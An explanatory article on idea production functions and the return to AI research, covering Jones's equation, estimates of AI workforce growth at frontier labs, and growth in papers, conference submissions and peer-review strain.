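# Growth of the AI research workforce and declining research productivity

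## The basic model of how research effort becomes progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to improve how AI systems are built and trained, through new network designs, new training methods, better data and faster software. The number of researchers has grown quickly for more than a decade, as have the number of papers they publish and the computing power they use for experiments. AI systems have also improved quickly over that time, but each researcher may be achieving less than before. If a field employs ten times as many people as it once did, and its technology still improves by the same percentage each year, then each person accounts for a tenth as much of that improvement, and productivity per person has fallen by 90 percent.

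Economists observed this pattern in other technologies well before AI, and they study it by treating research as production, with effort as the input and improvements as the output. An idea production function is an equation for how fast a technology improves, given the research effort and the technology's current level. Much of the quantitative argument about the future pace of AI relies on one such equation, which the American economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995.

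### Measuring effort and progress

Research effort is the total input to research in a period. In AI it consists of people, computing power for experiments and, recently, work by AI systems. The simplest models count only people, and even that takes care, because a thousand new graduates add less than a thousand leading scientists. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers to get an "effective number of researchers", the number of people the budget could have hired at that wage. Less able recruits earn less, so they add less to the count, and spending on equipment is counted in the same units.

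Output is harder to measure because ideas have no natural unit. Ideas are usually measured by their effect, so that one unit of ideas raises the level of the technology by a fixed percentage. For AI, that level is often taken to be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Training compute is the computation used in the run that produces a released model. When a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. That is about nine and a half doublings in seven years, or one every nine months.

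These figures are rough. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It adds that most of the measured gain might come from better training data, so "algorithmic" may be the wrong label.

Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 20 percent a year, or 0.02 percentage points each. If the field grows to 4,000 researchers and the technology still improves by 20 percent a year, each contributes 0.005 percentage points, and research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level.

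### Jones's equation

The growth models of the early 1990s had no room for such a fall. In Paul Romer's model of 1990, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers. A fixed number of them could therefore sustain exponential growth forever, and doubling their number would double the growth rate for good. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the record of the industrialized economies did not fit. Research effort had grown enormously, and growth rates had not followed. He kept the idea that growth comes from research but let the level of technology affect how hard the next improvement is. In today's usual notation:

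growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Ignoring the minus sign, the two exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the growth rate rises when more people do research at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. Below 1, they produce less because some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". For example, two teams might run the same experiment or race to the same result. At λ = 0.5, doubling the workforce raises the growth rate by only 41 percent. The exponent could exceed 1 if researchers help one another enough, and there is no consensus on the right number. Bloom and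 colleagues set λ to 1, partly because their wage adjustment already discounts weaker recruits, and partly because crowding should matter less when a field grows gradually than when it doubles within a year. When they repeated their calculations with λ = 0.75, the declines in research productivity shrank by roughly a quarter, but nearly all of them remained.

The exponent β (beta) describes how the difficulty of further improvement changes as the technology advances. When β is above zero, each one percent rise in A lowers the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve by about β percent, as one would expect if researchers make the easy improvements first. Past discoveries can also help by supplying tools and concepts for later ones, and β reflects the balance of the two effects. At β = 0 they cancel, and with λ = 1 the equation reduces to Romer's. A negative β would mean that each discovery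 makes the next proportional gain easier.

Suppose now that the workforce grows at a steady rate, and ask when the technology will do the same. The right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, so the push from extra researchers must exactly offset the drag from harder ideas. L^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of L, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. Setting these equal gives

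λ × growth rate of L = β × growth rate of A

and so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. In steady growth, the technology's efficiency grows r times as fast as the research workforce. With 10 percent more researchers each year, efficiency grows by about 5 percent a year if r is 0.5 and by about 20 percent if r is 2. Put another way, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

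The formula now includes the growth rate of the workforce but not its size. Jones's result broke with earlier theory on this point. According to Jones, long-run growth depends on quantities that economists usually take as given, including population growth. A country or field that doubles its number of researchers and then stops adding more will progress faster for a while and end up with better technology than it would otherwise have had, but its growth rate will then gradually fall toward zero. In a later review, Jones argued that American growth had exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years, partly because of rising education and research intensity, and that growth at the frontier could therefore slow markedly.

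### The cost of the next doubling

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for fitting the equation to data, gives the equation's exact solution. When λ = 1, r is 1/β and every researcher-year adds the same amount to A^β, whenever it takes place. Each time A doubles, A^β grows by a factor of 2^β, so the next doubling takes 2^β, or 2^(1/r), times as many researcher-years as the last. This multiplier is 4 when r is 0.5, 2 when r is 1, and about 1.41 when r is 2.

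If the first doubling of efficiency takes 100 researcher-years, the following ones cost:

| Doubling | r = 0.5 (β = 2) | r = 1 (β = 1) | r = 2 (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 400 | 200 | 141 |
| Third | 1,600 | 400 | 200 |
| Fourth | 6,400 | 800 | 283 |
| Fifth | 25,600 | 1,600 | 400 |

A fixed team of 100 people would finish the first doubling in a year in all three cases. The fifth doubling would take 256 years at r = 0.5, 16 years at r = 1 and 4 years at r = 2. To maintain one doubling a year, the team would have to quadruple every year at r = 0.5, double every year at r = 1 and grow by 41 percent a year at r = 2. Growth of 41 percent a year is still fast, but a successful industry might manage it for quite a while.

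*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains r in terms of how much efficiency rises when the number of researchers doubles: r is 1 if efficiency also doubles and 2 if it quadruples. This common shorthand holds in the long run but leaves out time. When the new researchers start, only the speed of progress changes, and the level of efficiency rises to match as their work accumulates.

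### Harder ideas and slower progress

"Ideas are getting harder to find" means that β is above zero, so a fixed workforce would make slower progress today than in the past. This is true in all three columns of the table, including the one where r is 2. Whether progress actually slows also depends on how fast the workforce grows. Progress speeds up when λ times the growth rate of the workforce exceeds β times the growth rate of the technology, and slows when it falls short. For example, suppose the workforce and efficiency both grow by 30 percent a year in a field with r = 1. If workforce growth falls to 10 percent a year, progress will also slow toward 10 percent, even though β has not changed.

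A steep fall in research productivity may mean that ideas are running out quickly, or only that the field has been recruiting quickly. In steady growth, the technology's growth rate is constant by definition, so research productivity, which is that rate divided by the size of the workforce, falls exactly as fast as the workforce grows. This happens at any positive r.

Computer chips show how much the two can differ. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in chips fell by 6.8 percent a year, faster than in the American economy as a whole. But the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year over the same period, and dividing the rate of decline by this growth rate gives a β of only 0.2, against more than 3 for the whole economy. With λ = 1, r is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the economy. They attribute the steep fall to demand for better chips, which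 was strong enough to justify adding many researchers even as research productivity declined. *Draft for comment*, an essay subtitled "Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation", says that readers from outside academic economics have often misunderstood the paper on this point.

One can also fairly object to the word "harder", because it depends on measuring progress in percentages. Cunningham and colleagues instead write Jones's equation for the absolute change in A, which makes the exponent on A equal to 1 − β. At β = 0.5 that exponent is positive, so with the number of researchers fixed, each one adds more units of efficiency as the technology advances. Research productivity still falls, because the existing total grows faster than the additions. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper by Bloom and colleagues, asks why proportional growth should be the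 benchmark. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For AI, the percentage scale has a practical justification. Cunningham and colleagues note that measured capability has risen roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. If better algorithms act like extra compute, each doubling of efficiency adds about the same amount of capability, however efficient the algorithms already are.

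The steady-growth formula estimates r by dividing one growth rate by another, which can give a badly wrong answer when growth is not steady. Erdil and colleagues show this with Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year while the number of tests its developers ran, a stand-in for research effort, grew by 23 percent. Dividing these rates gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the equation to the full record gives about 0.83.

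Estimating λ and β separately is harder still. When effort and technology both grow exponentially, any pair of values with the right ratio fits the data about equally well. In the American data that Bloom and colleagues used, the two series move so closely together that 67 years of observations provide about as much information about the separate exponents as three independent observations would. This is one reason the debate about AI focuses on r.

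### If research labour becomes abundant

So far the number of researchers has been an outside input to the equation. Companies and universities decide how many people to hire, and r determines how much progress those people make. AI systems that can do research would change this, because the size of the research workforce would then depend on the technology it was improving. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest case, in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power. If those systems become twice as efficient to run, the same chips supply twice as much research labour.

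The pace of progress then depends on the multipliers from the table. At r = 0.5, the next doubling requires four times as much research but the workforce is only twice as large, so the doubling takes twice as long as the last one and progress keeps slowing. At r = 1, the research required and the workforce both double, so the pace stays the same. At r = 2, the research required rises by 41 percent while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating without any new people or chips. The dividing line is also r = 1 for other values of λ. Ideas get harder to find whether r is above or below 1, and published estimates of r for software include values on both sides.

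In this argument, A is the efficiency of running AI systems, but many of the available measurements are of training efficiency, and the two need not improve together. The argument also assumes that thinking is the only input to research. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments that test their ideas, and better software may not greatly reduce the computing power they need. Epoch AI concedes that the simple model would then overstate the case for runaway progress.

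## How many people work on AI research and engineering

Estimates of the number of AI researchers, which is L in Jones's equation, range from a few thousand to more than half a million. The larger counts include people such as a programmer who adapts a free model to read hospital scans and publishes the result. The smaller counts include only the staff of the few companies that train the most capable models, or only those staff who develop new methods.

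The growth rate of the workforce matters more than its size for estimating the return to research, r. In steady growth, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the workforce, so a count that misses half of the field every year still gives the right value of r. The estimate will be wrong if the missing share changes. If an analyst finds half of all researchers in one year and three quarters of them five years later, because more of them have put their work online, the count will rise by 50 percent even if the field has not grown. All the usual ways of counting AI researchers are open to some error of this kind.

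### People with AI job titles

The broadest counts are based on job titles and skills. An analyst lists terms such as "machine learning engineer" or "deep learning" and searches for them in job advertisements or in profiles on networking sites such as LinkedIn. The result depends largely on which terms the analyst chooses. Including "data scientist" adds many people who analyse sales figures, but leaving it out misses some people who design new models. Official statistics offer little help because the US government has no separate occupational category for AI researchers, and counts them under headings such as computer research scientist, data scientist and software developer.

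Job titles are also little help in counting researchers at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because some of these companies give researchers and engineers the same title. TrueUp, which tracks hiring at technology firms, lists the theoretical computer scientist Jelani Nelson among Anthropic's arrivals of July 2026 as a "Member of Technical Staff", so a search for "AI researcher" would not find him.

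Counts of job titles probably overstate growth during a boom, because some people take a fashionable new title while doing the same work. A statistician who becomes an "AI scientist" in this way adds one person to the total. The overstatement is hard to measure without an agreed list of titles.

### Authors and inventors

A stricter method counts only people who have produced AI work that outsiders can observe, such as research, data deposits and new models. Using data from the company Zeki, which applies this method, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries with published totals have about 523,000 in all, 42 percent of them in the United States.

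The charts call these people "top" authors and inventors, but any quality threshold must be fairly low, since about one in every 900 inhabitants of Switzerland is included. Counting only people with doctorates gives a narrower group. About 42 percent of the Americans in the data hold one, or roughly 93,000 people, compared with 18.5 percent in India, or about 9,300. The American total is more than four times India's if everyone counts, and about ten times India's if only people with doctorates do.

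The largest gap is China, which Zeki does not cover. Chinese patents made up 74 percent of all AI patents granted in 2024, and China contributed to 41 of that year's 100 most-cited AI papers. National patent rules differ, so the patent share may be a poor measure of the number of inventors. Even so, a world total that included China would have to be well above 523,000.

Two opposing trends may also be changing the share of researchers that Zeki can find. According to Stanford HAI, the code-sharing site GitHub now hosts 5.6 million AI projects, and uploads to Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, have tripled since 2023. Each upload can make another person visible, including people who have only made small changes to someone else's model. Meanwhile, the leading companies disclose less. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and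 a researcher whose employer keeps such work private may leave no trace. The Zeki totals cover a single year, so they show the workforce's size but not its growth rate.

### Authors at leading conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at a few annual conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. An analyst can count the authors by listing the names on accepted papers and removing duplicates. Reviewers have already judged these papers. The proceedings also go back decades, so the analyst can calculate a growth rate.

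A count of published authors may treat two researchers with the same name as one person, or count one researcher twice if they only sometimes use a middle initial. Counting over five years instead of one includes people who publish every other year, but also students who have since left the field. Growth in team size is harder to correct for. If the average paper goes from four authors to five, author credits rise by 25 percent even if the number of papers stays the same. That increase could reflect more labour behind each paper or more generous credit for small contributions.

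The conferences also accept more papers as they grow, so being an author at a leading conference may not mean the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2012. Conference counts miss company researchers who are not allowed to publish. If these researchers' share of the field is rising, the counts will understate workforce growth at the companies that train the most capable models. Totals also vary greatly with the choice of conferences and years, so readers need to know both to interpret a figure.

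### Staff at frontier labs

The fullest public record of staff numbers at the frontier labs is a database that Epoch AI compiles from company statements and press reports, updated as recently as 23 November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*). According to *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), the database tries to count full-time, permanent employees and puts contractors, such as people who label data part-time, in a separate category. Each entry has a confidence rating. A specific figure from the company is rated "confident", and a credible report from insiders is rated "likely".

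The staff counts in the database don't all measure the same thing. The figure for OpenAI in 2016, 52 people, comes from a tax return on which OpenAI reported how many people it had employed during the calendar year, including any who left before December. Of the 40 staff counts in the database in September 2025, 16 were for a named division, so they may not be comparable with totals for a whole company.

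Anthropic's share offering has since produced better evidence. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October, and American law penalises companies for false statements in such documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. This 5.6-fold increase in 21 months equals 2.7-fold growth a year at a steady pace, or a doubling about every eight months.

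Earlier figures suggest that Anthropic once grew even faster. The technology news outlet The Information reported in 2023 that Anthropic's staff had grown from 85 to 300 since the start of that year. Growth from 85 people at the start of 2023 to 5,300 in September 2026 averages 3-fold a year.

These numbers provide a check on other estimates. Market-research firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ sell headcounts for thousands of companies. Growth rates fitted in autumn 2025, mostly to data from such firms, were about 2-fold a year for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind. Press reports and company statements gave 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. Anthropic's 2.7-fold growth in the filing is about halfway between its two estimates.

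Market-research figures and press reports differ far more for OpenAI. The market-research figures put its staff at about 7,400 in autumn 2025. The trend in the press reports implies only about 2,600 people in mid-2025, and OpenAI would not reach 7,400 until 2027. The lower figure is more plausible. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023, so it would have had to more than triple in size each year to reach 7,400 by autumn 2025. Doubling each year would have given it about 3,000. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has also cautioned against the higher numbers.

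Market-research firms do not publish their methods, so outsiders do not know exactly why their numbers are higher. The firms may combine LinkedIn profiles, company surveys and news stories. Profiles could easily inflate a total, since contractors may list the company as their employer and former staff may forget to update their pages. Some estimates also give only a year, so anyone fitting a trend has to choose a date within it. That choice can change the annual growth multiple by as much as 0.4, enough to turn 2-fold growth into 2.4-fold.

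Market-research firms' headcount estimates are not always too high, though. In mid-2026 TrueUp, using data from another provider, estimated that Anthropic had 4,000 employees and had grown 171 percent over 12 months. Assuming steady growth between the two dates in the filing, the company had about 4,100 employees at the end of June and had grown at almost the same rate. The high estimates for OpenAI are therefore not a reason to discount every market-research figure.

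Google DeepMind's workforce is also hard to measure because it is one division of a much larger company. It had about 6,700 staff in autumn 2025, but half the observations behind its 1.4-fold growth rate come from a single source. Epoch AI warns that its headcount is not exactly comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside the AI division. Some of Google's AI specialists may also work outside it. Reorganisations can also look like growth. When Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, the division gained many researchers whom Google already employed.

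### How many of the staff do research

A frontier lab also employs salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and accountants. Companies rarely publish a breakdown of their staff by role, but they advertise their vacancies. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the openings listed at several labs in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work had risen from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3 percent of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all and roughly 50 in research.

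Much of the increase came from technical jobs helping customers use AI, which rose from 5 to 11 percent of openings at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. People in these jobs may be skilled engineers with "AI" in their titles, so a count of job titles would include them, but they mostly put existing models to use. Anthropic has many customers for them to help, with nearly 2,000 each paying at least $1 million a year, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026).

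Denain and Hutcheson point out that job openings are a poor guide to existing staff. One advertisement might lead to ten hires or none, and a team with 20 vacancies might be large and growing or might not exist yet. Labs may also recruit well-known researchers without advertising. It is also unclear which jobs count as research. Anthropic was hiring people to build simulated environments in which models learn new skills, and OpenAI wanted engineers to design chips. Both kinds of work can lead to better AI systems, and there is a case for counting both as research. The 12 and 7 percent figures are therefore more useful for showing the direction of hiring than for estimating how many researchers each company has.

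That direction could still greatly affect measured growth. Suppose that half of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 were researchers, and that researchers made up 12 percent of the 4,360 people it added by September 2026. Its research staff would have grown from 470 to about 990, or 1.5-fold a year, while its total staff grew 2.7-fold a year. The one-half starting share is a guess, and research may have had a larger share of openings earlier in the period. But total staff will grow faster than research staff whenever researchers make up a smaller share of new hires than of existing staff.

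Counting all staff rather than only research staff changes r substantially. In steady growth, r equals the doubling time of the workforce divided by the doubling time of efficiency, which is about nine months according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If the workforce doubles every eight months, as Anthropic's total staff did, r would be about 0.9. If it doubles every 19 months, as Anthropic's research staff did in the example, r would be just over 2. Neither number is a serious estimate, because every lab draws on ideas from the whole field and Anthropic was founded only in 2021. But they fall on either side of r = 1, the threshold for runaway progress in the simple model.

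Bloom and colleagues' method, which divides spending by a standard wage, would avoid some of these problems, but it would count a rise in a company's pay per employee as extra labour, even if those employees produced no more ideas. Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were $3.15 billion, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, EconoTimes reports. If headcount grew 2.7-fold over the same period, spending per employee roughly doubled. Share-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion increase. Anthropic linked the rise in share-based pay to its larger staff, but headcount alone cannot explain a doubling per employee, and the company's much higher value probably contributed.

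The available counts differ as much in their growth rates as in their size:

| Who counts | Latest figure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI job titles | Depends on the titles chosen | — | — |
| AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, without China | About 523,000 (2025) | — | — |
| AI authors and inventors in the United States | 220,520 (2025) | — | — |
| The same, with a doctorate | About 93,000 (2025) | — | — |
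| Authors at leading conferences | Depends on the conferences and years chosen | — | — |
| Google DeepMind staff | About 6,700 (autumn 2025) | 1.4-fold | 25 months |
| OpenAI staff, mostly from market-research firms | About 7,400 (autumn 2025) | 2-fold | 12 months |
| OpenAI staff, from press and company reports | About 2,600 (mid-2025, implied by trend) | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Anthropic staff, from its filing | About 5,300 (September 2026) | 2.7-fold | 8 months |
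| Anthropic research staff, in the example above | About 990 (September 2026) | 1.5-fold | 19 months |

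## The growth of AI papers and conference submissions

Papers offer a longer record of AI research than staff counts do, since databases cover decades of publications, but estimates of their growth vary widely. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, doubling about every eight years. Growth in 2024 was only 6.3 percent. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) reports that AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, grew roughly tenfold every six years, doubling every 22 months.

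### Why the estimates differ

Most of the gap comes from what each count includes. Stanford HAI takes English-language journal articles, conference papers, preprints and books from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and uses a program to compare their titles and abstracts with a list of 15,000 computer science topics. Its definition of AI covers 41 percent of the computer science publications in the catalogue, including about 21,000 in 2024 on knowledge-based systems, an older branch of the field. A field defined this broadly was already large in 2013, so its percentage growth has been modest. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found a similarly slow pace in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, with publications and patents doubling every ten years.

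arXiv received fewer than 30 AI papers a year in the mid-1990s. Some of the growth since then probably came from already active researchers who started using the site. By the first half of 2020, AI papers made up 20 percent of all uploads, according to *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020).

Even within arXiv, the growth rate depends on the category. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that papers in the machine learning category, cs.LG, increased tenfold between 2015 and 2020, doubling every 18 months. Contaldi (2026), a physicist, found from arXiv's records that cs.LG grew by only 18 percent a year from January 2022 to November 2025, while the artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, grew by 47 percent a year. Authors choose these labels, and their habits may have changed. Around 2020, cs.AI leaned towards symbolic methods, which rely on explicit rules and logic, and its share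 of AI papers was falling. Its later growth may partly reflect authors adding the label to papers on language models. Many papers also carry several labels, so adding the categories together would count them more than once.

Delays in indexing may explain some of the recent slowdown in OpenAlex data. Stanford HAI warns that papers often appear on arXiv first and that OpenAlex can take time to record where they were later published. The share of papers with no known country also jumped to 39 percent in 2024, which suggests that the newest records are incomplete. The 6.3 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that AI research is levelling off.

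### Submissions and attendance

Conference submissions have grown at rates closer to arXiv's. ICML (2026) reports 24,661 submissions to its July 2026 conference, about twice the 12,107 it received a year earlier. The 2025 figure comes from an ICML email quoted in the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* and excludes papers rejected without review, which the 2026 figure may include, so the comparison is slightly uncertain. Submissions to ICLR rose by 68 percent in a year, from 11,603 to 19,525, according to ICLR (2026). NeurIPS had 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). AAAI, an older and broader AI conference, sent 22,977 papers to full review for its 2026 meeting.

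The table compares the growth of the main series. Its starting figures for conference papers come from the Wikipedia articles *International Conference on Machine Learning* and *International Conference on Learning Representations*, and from Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*.

| Series | Start | Latest | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in OpenAlex | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) | 99 months |
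| arXiv papers in cs.LG, 2015–20 | — | Tenfold increase | 18 months |
| arXiv papers in cs.LG, 2022–25 | — | 18% a year | 51 months |
| arXiv papers in cs.AI, 2022–25 | — | 47% a year | 22 months |
| ICLR submissions | 490 (2017) | 19,525 (2026) | 20 months |
| ICML submissions | 1,037 (2015) | 24,661 (2026) | 29 months |
| NeurIPS accepted papers | 90 (1987) | 5,290 (2025) | 78 months |
| ICLR attendance | 1,950 (2018) | 9,954 (2026) | 41 months |
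| ICML attendance | 2,429 (2017) | 22,789 (2026) | 33 months |

Growth in individual years varied widely around these averages. ICML submissions rose by 2 percent between 2021 and 2022 and by 104 percent between 2025 and 2026. NeurIPS has the longest doubling time of the three conferences mainly because its data series starts in 1987, long before the recent boom.

The number of accepted papers adds little information beyond the number of submissions. ICML accepted 6,552 papers in 2026 and ICLR 5,357, each about 27 percent of submissions, while NeurIPS accepted 24.5 percent in 2025. If a conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, its accepted papers will double when its submissions double, whether or not the number of good ideas has changed. The acceptance rate also depends on which submissions are counted. Authors withdrew 5,042 of ICLR's 2026 submissions and the organisers rejected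 another 779 for breaking rules, so ICLR accepted 39 percent of the papers on which it reached a decision.

Attendance is a poor guide to the size of the field, because it also depends on the venue, the cost of travel and the sale of online tickets. ICLR's attendance, for example, fell by 11 percent in 2026 while its submissions rose by 68 percent. ICML drew 6,483 people in 2019 and just over 8,000 in 2025. In 2026 it sold out for the first time, with 20,456 people in person and 2,333 online. NeurIPS is the largest of these conferences, with about 26,400 participants in 2025 according to Stanford HAI, compared with 6,300 at AAAI. The NeurIPS web page *2026 Conference* lists a main site in Sydney and satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris.

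### The strain on peer review

Each submission needs several reviewers, who are mostly volunteers and often have their own papers under review. An area chair oversees a batch of papers and recommends which to accept. At ICLR, the number of reviewers grew by 18 percent between 2025 and 2026, while submissions rose by 68 percent. ICLR (2026) reports that 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews for the 2026 conference, or just over four each. ICLR also doubled its area chairs, and the number of submissions per chair fell from 14 to 12. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, leimao reports having 16 papers to handle, more than at any previous conference, and finding it hard to fit the work around a job.

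Experienced reviewers are scarcer than the totals suggest. Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. This is partly because many new authors cannot yet review. By comparing names, ICLR found that about 20 percent of its 2026 submissions had no author on the final list of reviewers and chairs. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from its earlier lists of top reviewers, to assess 454 workshop proposals, and recruited 353.

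Peer review was already inconsistent before the latest surge in submissions. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent a sample of submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers each time, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Most of the disagreement concerned borderline papers, since the committees agreed fairly well on which papers were weak.

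This randomness gives authors a reason to resubmit rejected papers, and each attempt adds to the submission totals. In the extreme case of a pure lottery with a 25 percent chance of acceptance, a paper whose authors never gave up would be submitted four times on average. If authors became more persistent, submissions would rise even if nobody did more research.

The gap between growth at ICML and on arXiv suggests that something of this kind is happening. ICML submissions doubled in 2026, but arXiv papers rose by only 25 percent in cs.LG and 43 percent in cs.AI in the first nine months of the year. The comparison is loose because both categories include much work that is never submitted to ICML. Some of the difference could also come from resubmitted papers, authors who switched to ICML from other conferences, or submissions that were not posted on arXiv.

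Several conferences and arXiv now limit submissions. AAAI allows each author at most ten submissions to the main track of its 2027 conference, and it rejects a paper after the first of two review phases if the reviews are sufficiently negative. In 2027, ICLR will allow each author only one paper that has no author qualified to review. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted at most two new papers a month from each submitter. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues object in particular to "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme, and say that generative AI has made the problem worse.

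The share of AI-written text has been measured for only a few groups of papers and reviews. NeurIPS (2026) used a commercial detector on submissions to its position paper track, which is for papers that argue for a point of view. It decided to reject 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent, for breaking its rules on AI use, and asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 12.7 percent. These shares may be higher than in the main track because position papers can be written without running experiments. Contaldi cites an estimate that 21 percent of reviews at a major machine learning conference in late 2025 were written entirely by AI.

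Detectors make mistakes, and ICLR did not reject papers based on their results alone. It looked for references to publications that do not exist, which a language model may invent, and at least three people checked each flagged paper before ICLR rejected it. Some organisers are also trying AI reviewers. For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave every paper in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human reviews, and its system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day.

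### Papers as a measure of effort

Some studies use paper counts to stand for research effort, the input in Jones's equation. An exact relation shows when this works:

papers = authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

"Authors" here means distinct people, and the last two terms are averages. The number of papers is proportional to the number of authors only if the ratio of those averages stays constant.

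Contaldi tested this relation on mathematics, where monthly papers on arXiv more than doubled, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. The number of distinct authors grew by only 64 percent, so estimating the workforce from paper counts would have overstated its growth. The average author's output rose from 1.11 papers a month to 1.27, and the average team shrank from 2.33 people to 2.09. In logarithmic terms, the increase in authors accounted for 67 percent of the growth in papers, higher output per author for 18 percent and smaller teams for 15 percent.

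AI tools are a likely cause. The surge in mathematics followed the release of models that can work on their own for long periods, and single-author papers rose fastest. For Contaldi's own study, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 gathered the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a working week. If this becomes common, a paper from 2026 will take much less human labour to produce than one from 2024.

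There is no comparable break in the AI categories of arXiv. Between December 2025 and September 2026, papers in cs.AI were about 5 percent below their earlier trend, and papers in cs.CL, which covers language, were about 21 percent below theirs. Those trends were very steep, though, and AI researchers may have adopted the tools earlier and more gradually. The figures for mathematics show how much a paper count can mislead, but Contaldi did not break AI papers down by author, so the analysis does not show how much the counts mislead in AI.

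Paper counts can also understate the growth of research effort. If each paper takes more people, the number of papers will grow more slowly than effort. The same happens if a rising share of work is done at companies and not published. Stanford HAI attributes only 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024 to industry, which produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025. Paper counts also omit the computing power used for experiments, which is another part of research effort.

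The estimated return to research, r, depends heavily on which series is used to measure research effort. With efficiency doubling every nine months, the steady-growth formula gives an r of about 11 for OpenAlex publications, so each doubling of efficiency would need only 7 percent more research than the last. For ICLR submissions, r is about 2.2, and each doubling would need 37 percent more. Neither estimate is credible. Growing teams and unpublished work would make both too high, while resubmissions and AI-written papers would make the ICLR value too low.

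### Papers as a measure of ideas

Douglas and Verstyuk treat publications as a measure of output. They compare papers and patents, which double every ten years, with computing resources, which double every two, so computing grows about 32-fold in the time papers double. They argue that researchers' labour is also crucial to explaining this ratio, which fits the idea that a field cannot produce many more papers just by buying computers.

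Counting papers is a questionable way to measure ideas because a minor variation counts as much as a new method. Jones's equation requires ideas to be counted in units of equal effect. If papers were such units, the 2.5-fold rise in papers in OpenAlex between 2013 and 2024 should have made algorithmic efficiency improve 2.5 times as fast. If efficiency instead kept improving at a constant rate, the average paper's contribution fell by 60 percent. Such a fall could mean that ideas became harder to find, or only that researchers divided the same ideas among more papers.

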